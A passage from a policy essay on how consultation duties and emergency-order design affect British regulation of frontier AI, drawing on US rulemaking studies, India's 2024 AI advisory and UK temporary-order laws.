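In *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, Vimbai Dzimwasha and Rosa Hodgkin of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall operates, mostly supported the March plans. They agreed that consultation often becomes an exercise in compliance, and pointed out that it did not prevent the widely criticised NHS reorganisation of the early 2010s, although many people had raised concerns. The Institute's research on rapid policymaking found that a deadline can improve the process by making officials think harder about whom to consult, and can bring in the people who will carry out the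 policy from the start. In bad cases, officials use speed as a reason to skip consultation, or hold a token one that leaves participants disillusioned.

The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption was more hostile, and argued in *The government’s plans for consultations could threaten public trust in politics* (2026) that rushed policies often take longer to fix. It cited an estimate by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, that the government's reversals on disability benefits, winter fuel payments and business rates for pubs had cost taxpayers £8 billion.

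The £8 billion is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly represents savings and taxes that ministers gave up, and they could have predicted pensioners' anger without asking them. A consultation is more useful when ministers do not know what the problem will be, which is much more likely with a technical rule about AI models than with a cut to a popular benefit.

### American studies of rulemaking

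American researchers have studied this question for longer, because critics have complained since the 1980s that procedure has "ossified" federal rulemaking. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it reviewed 58 major standards from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and found an average of more than seven years.

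Notice and comment accounts for a small part of these long delays, since a comment period usually lasts one to three months. The office attributed OSHA's delays to several causes, including extra procedural requirements, changing priorities and the heavy burden of evidence that courts expect the agency to meet. That burden has more to do with the duty to explain a decision than with the duty to consult, so American fairness duties in the broad sense probably do slow OSHA down.

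Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the general claim statistically in a 2010 article. They found that procedural constraints did not significantly reduce agencies' ability to issue rules, and that rules subject to more constraints often came out sooner after they were proposed. This advantage shrank, and might reverse, for rules that had already taken a long time. Their 2012 study of the Department of the Interior, covering 1950 to 1990, also found little sign of serious ossification.

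Richard Pierce, a specialist in administrative law, answered that most of the Interior rules were too minor to show the problem. The figures also start from the date of the published proposal, so they leave out the years an agency that expects a lawsuit may spend preparing before it publishes anything.

Both sides may be right, because procedure seems to add little delay to routine rules but a great deal to rules that are expensive, technical and likely to end in court. A binding rule on frontier AI would be the second kind. But the comment period caused little of the delay to the Biden administration's reporting rule for AI developers.

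### The British law that did not arrive

Fairness duties cannot explain Britain's lack of a frontier AI law, because a government has no common-law duty to consult before it introduces a bill. The government began preparing a bill after the 2024 election, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*. A witness then told a UK Parliament committee that the promised consultation was rumoured to have slipped into the new year, and that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". By July 2025 ministers had still not filled the gap they had promised to fill, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

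The reasons ministers have given since then are political and economic. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that days later he told a Labour conference audience he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

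Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, replied that the copyright point overstated English law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim but is not forbidden to train. Even if Narayan were right, the ban would not affect a model that an American company trained at home and sold in Britain.

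On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Losing access is a serious worry for a country with few frontier developers of its own, but it depends on how companies would react to regulation, so a shorter consultation would not relieve it.

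The committee's report supports the same diagnosis. It finds ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and most of them are things that the government has no power to require or do:

- see a model before release;
- obtain evidence that a model is safe, and have someone independent check it;
- control how developers train models and use them internally before release;
- make developers report incidents;
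- restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- impose stronger safeguards on releases that cannot be reversed.

The other gaps concern the definition of acceptable risk, legal liability, and protection for whistleblowers, not consultation or hearings. The committee does agree that traditional methods are too slow in one respect, since it wants regulation to become more flexible as the technology changes.

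The inquiry was itself fairly quick. It opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which MPs then put directly to representatives of four developers. The AI Security Institute and government officials appeared on the final panel, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee agreed its report four weeks later and published it on 18 November. A select committee has an easier job than a minister, because its recommendations are not binding and so nobody sues over them, but it still heard the former employees, the developers and the government in a single day.

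### What India's ministry learned in two weeks

India is an example of a government announcing a policy first and listening afterwards. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised online platforms to seek the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory followed a row over an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot about the Prime Minister, Narendra Modi.

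Companies could not tell what India's permission requirement for AI covered because, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains, the text did not define terms such as "untested", "significant" or "Indian Internet". Within days a minister said on social media that the requirement was meant for large platforms and not start-ups, which the text had not made clear.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, "presumably" because of industry concerns, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The new version dropped the requirements for government permission and for status reports from platforms. It kept the rule that AI tools must not help users share unlawful content, and required labels on untested models.

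If officials did speak to companies before 1 March, they still missed problems that company lawyers would have raised almost immediately. Sending a draft to a dozen platforms and a start-up association, with three days to reply, would probably have led them to something close to the second version without the two weeks of confusion.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the episode more favourably, as evidence of the government's agility. The ministry acted within days of a controversy and corrected its mistake in a fortnight, when many governments would still have been drafting a discussion paper. Mistakes in guidance are fairly easy to correct. But acting first and correcting later works badly for a binding order, because a minister's clarification does not restore a developer's cancelled launch or bring back customers lost to a competitor.

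### Powers agreed in advance

Most questions that slow a consultation do not depend on a particular model. Parliament and the developers can argue now about what level of danger should trigger an order, how long a delay can last and who hears an appeal. In an emergency, the minister would then need to hear from the developer only about the facts.

The main British proposal of this kind was an emergency shutdown power, which the government rejected in September, a few days after peers called for it (Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The proposal can still progress, but the government's opposition makes it unlikely to become law. Five weeks later, on 19 October, ministers tabled the amendment on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with regulations and consultation to follow, as Telecompaper reported. This order is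 close to sensible, because Parliament grants a power while there is time to debate it, and ministers consult on the details before they need to use it. The objection in Smith's piece, that the bill would give ministers very broad discretion, is a reason to settle those details early.

Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a regulator for the most advanced AI that would work from flexible principles. But the regulator may have to consult again each time it changes a detailed requirement. Parliament could address this by writing a short notice period into the Act, such as five working days for urgent changes. After *BMA*, judges would be reluctant to require more than the Act does.

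Besides shortening notice, ministers can gain time by learning about a danger earlier. On 30 November, Burnham put forward four principles, including independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the developers, and rapid reporting of incidents. An official who sees a model's test results two months before release does not need an emergency procedure. The American framework's period of up to 30 days serves the same purpose, but only with companies that agree. Of the committee's ten gaps, the lack of a power to see models therefore probably delays ministers the most.

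### Temporary orders

Sometimes the warning will still come too late, and the minister will have to act before hearing anybody. Existing laws on other dangers allow this, but they limit how long the measure can last or make somebody review it:

| Law | What the government can do at once | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Food Safety Act 1990 (Britain) | Officials close a food business that poses an imminent health risk | They must apply to a court within three days, or the closure lapses |
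| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | Ministers make emergency regulations | Parliament must approve them within seven days of seeing them, and they lapse after 30 days |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act 1970 (US) | OSHA issues a standard without comments if workers face "grave danger" | It should issue a permanent standard, after comments, within six months |

The food law is the closest model for an order against one developer. It also requires the local authority to compensate the business if the authority does not apply to the court in time, or if the court finds there was no imminent risk when officials closed the premises. This rule is unusual in English law and gives officials a reason to be careful. A similar rule for AI would be expensive, because 60 days of a frontier model's revenue could be billions of pounds. Parliament might cap compensation or limit it to cases where officials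 ignored evidence from the developer.

The OSHA power shows that a temporary order still needs a firm legal basis. In November 2021 the agency used it to make large employers require their staff to get vaccinated against Covid or tested weekly. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022, the same day it allowed a separate vaccine rule for hospitals and care homes. The majority thought Congress had not given a workplace safety agency power over a general public health risk, so OSHA could not issue the rule even through its emergency procedure.

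Temporary measures also tend to become permanent. American agencies often issue a rule before inviting comments, and in many cases they have never answered them. To keep emergency powers in general from becoming permanent, Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, suggested in 2004 that the legislature should have to renew them every two months, first by a simple majority and then by 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent.

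That would be too elaborate for one model, but a simpler version would suit an AI order. The minister acting alone could impose a delay of seven days, extend it to 60 only after hearing the developer, and extend it beyond 60 only with a judge's agreement. The developer would know from the first day when it could reply. The minister would have a reason to start gathering better evidence at once, since the order would otherwise end within a week.
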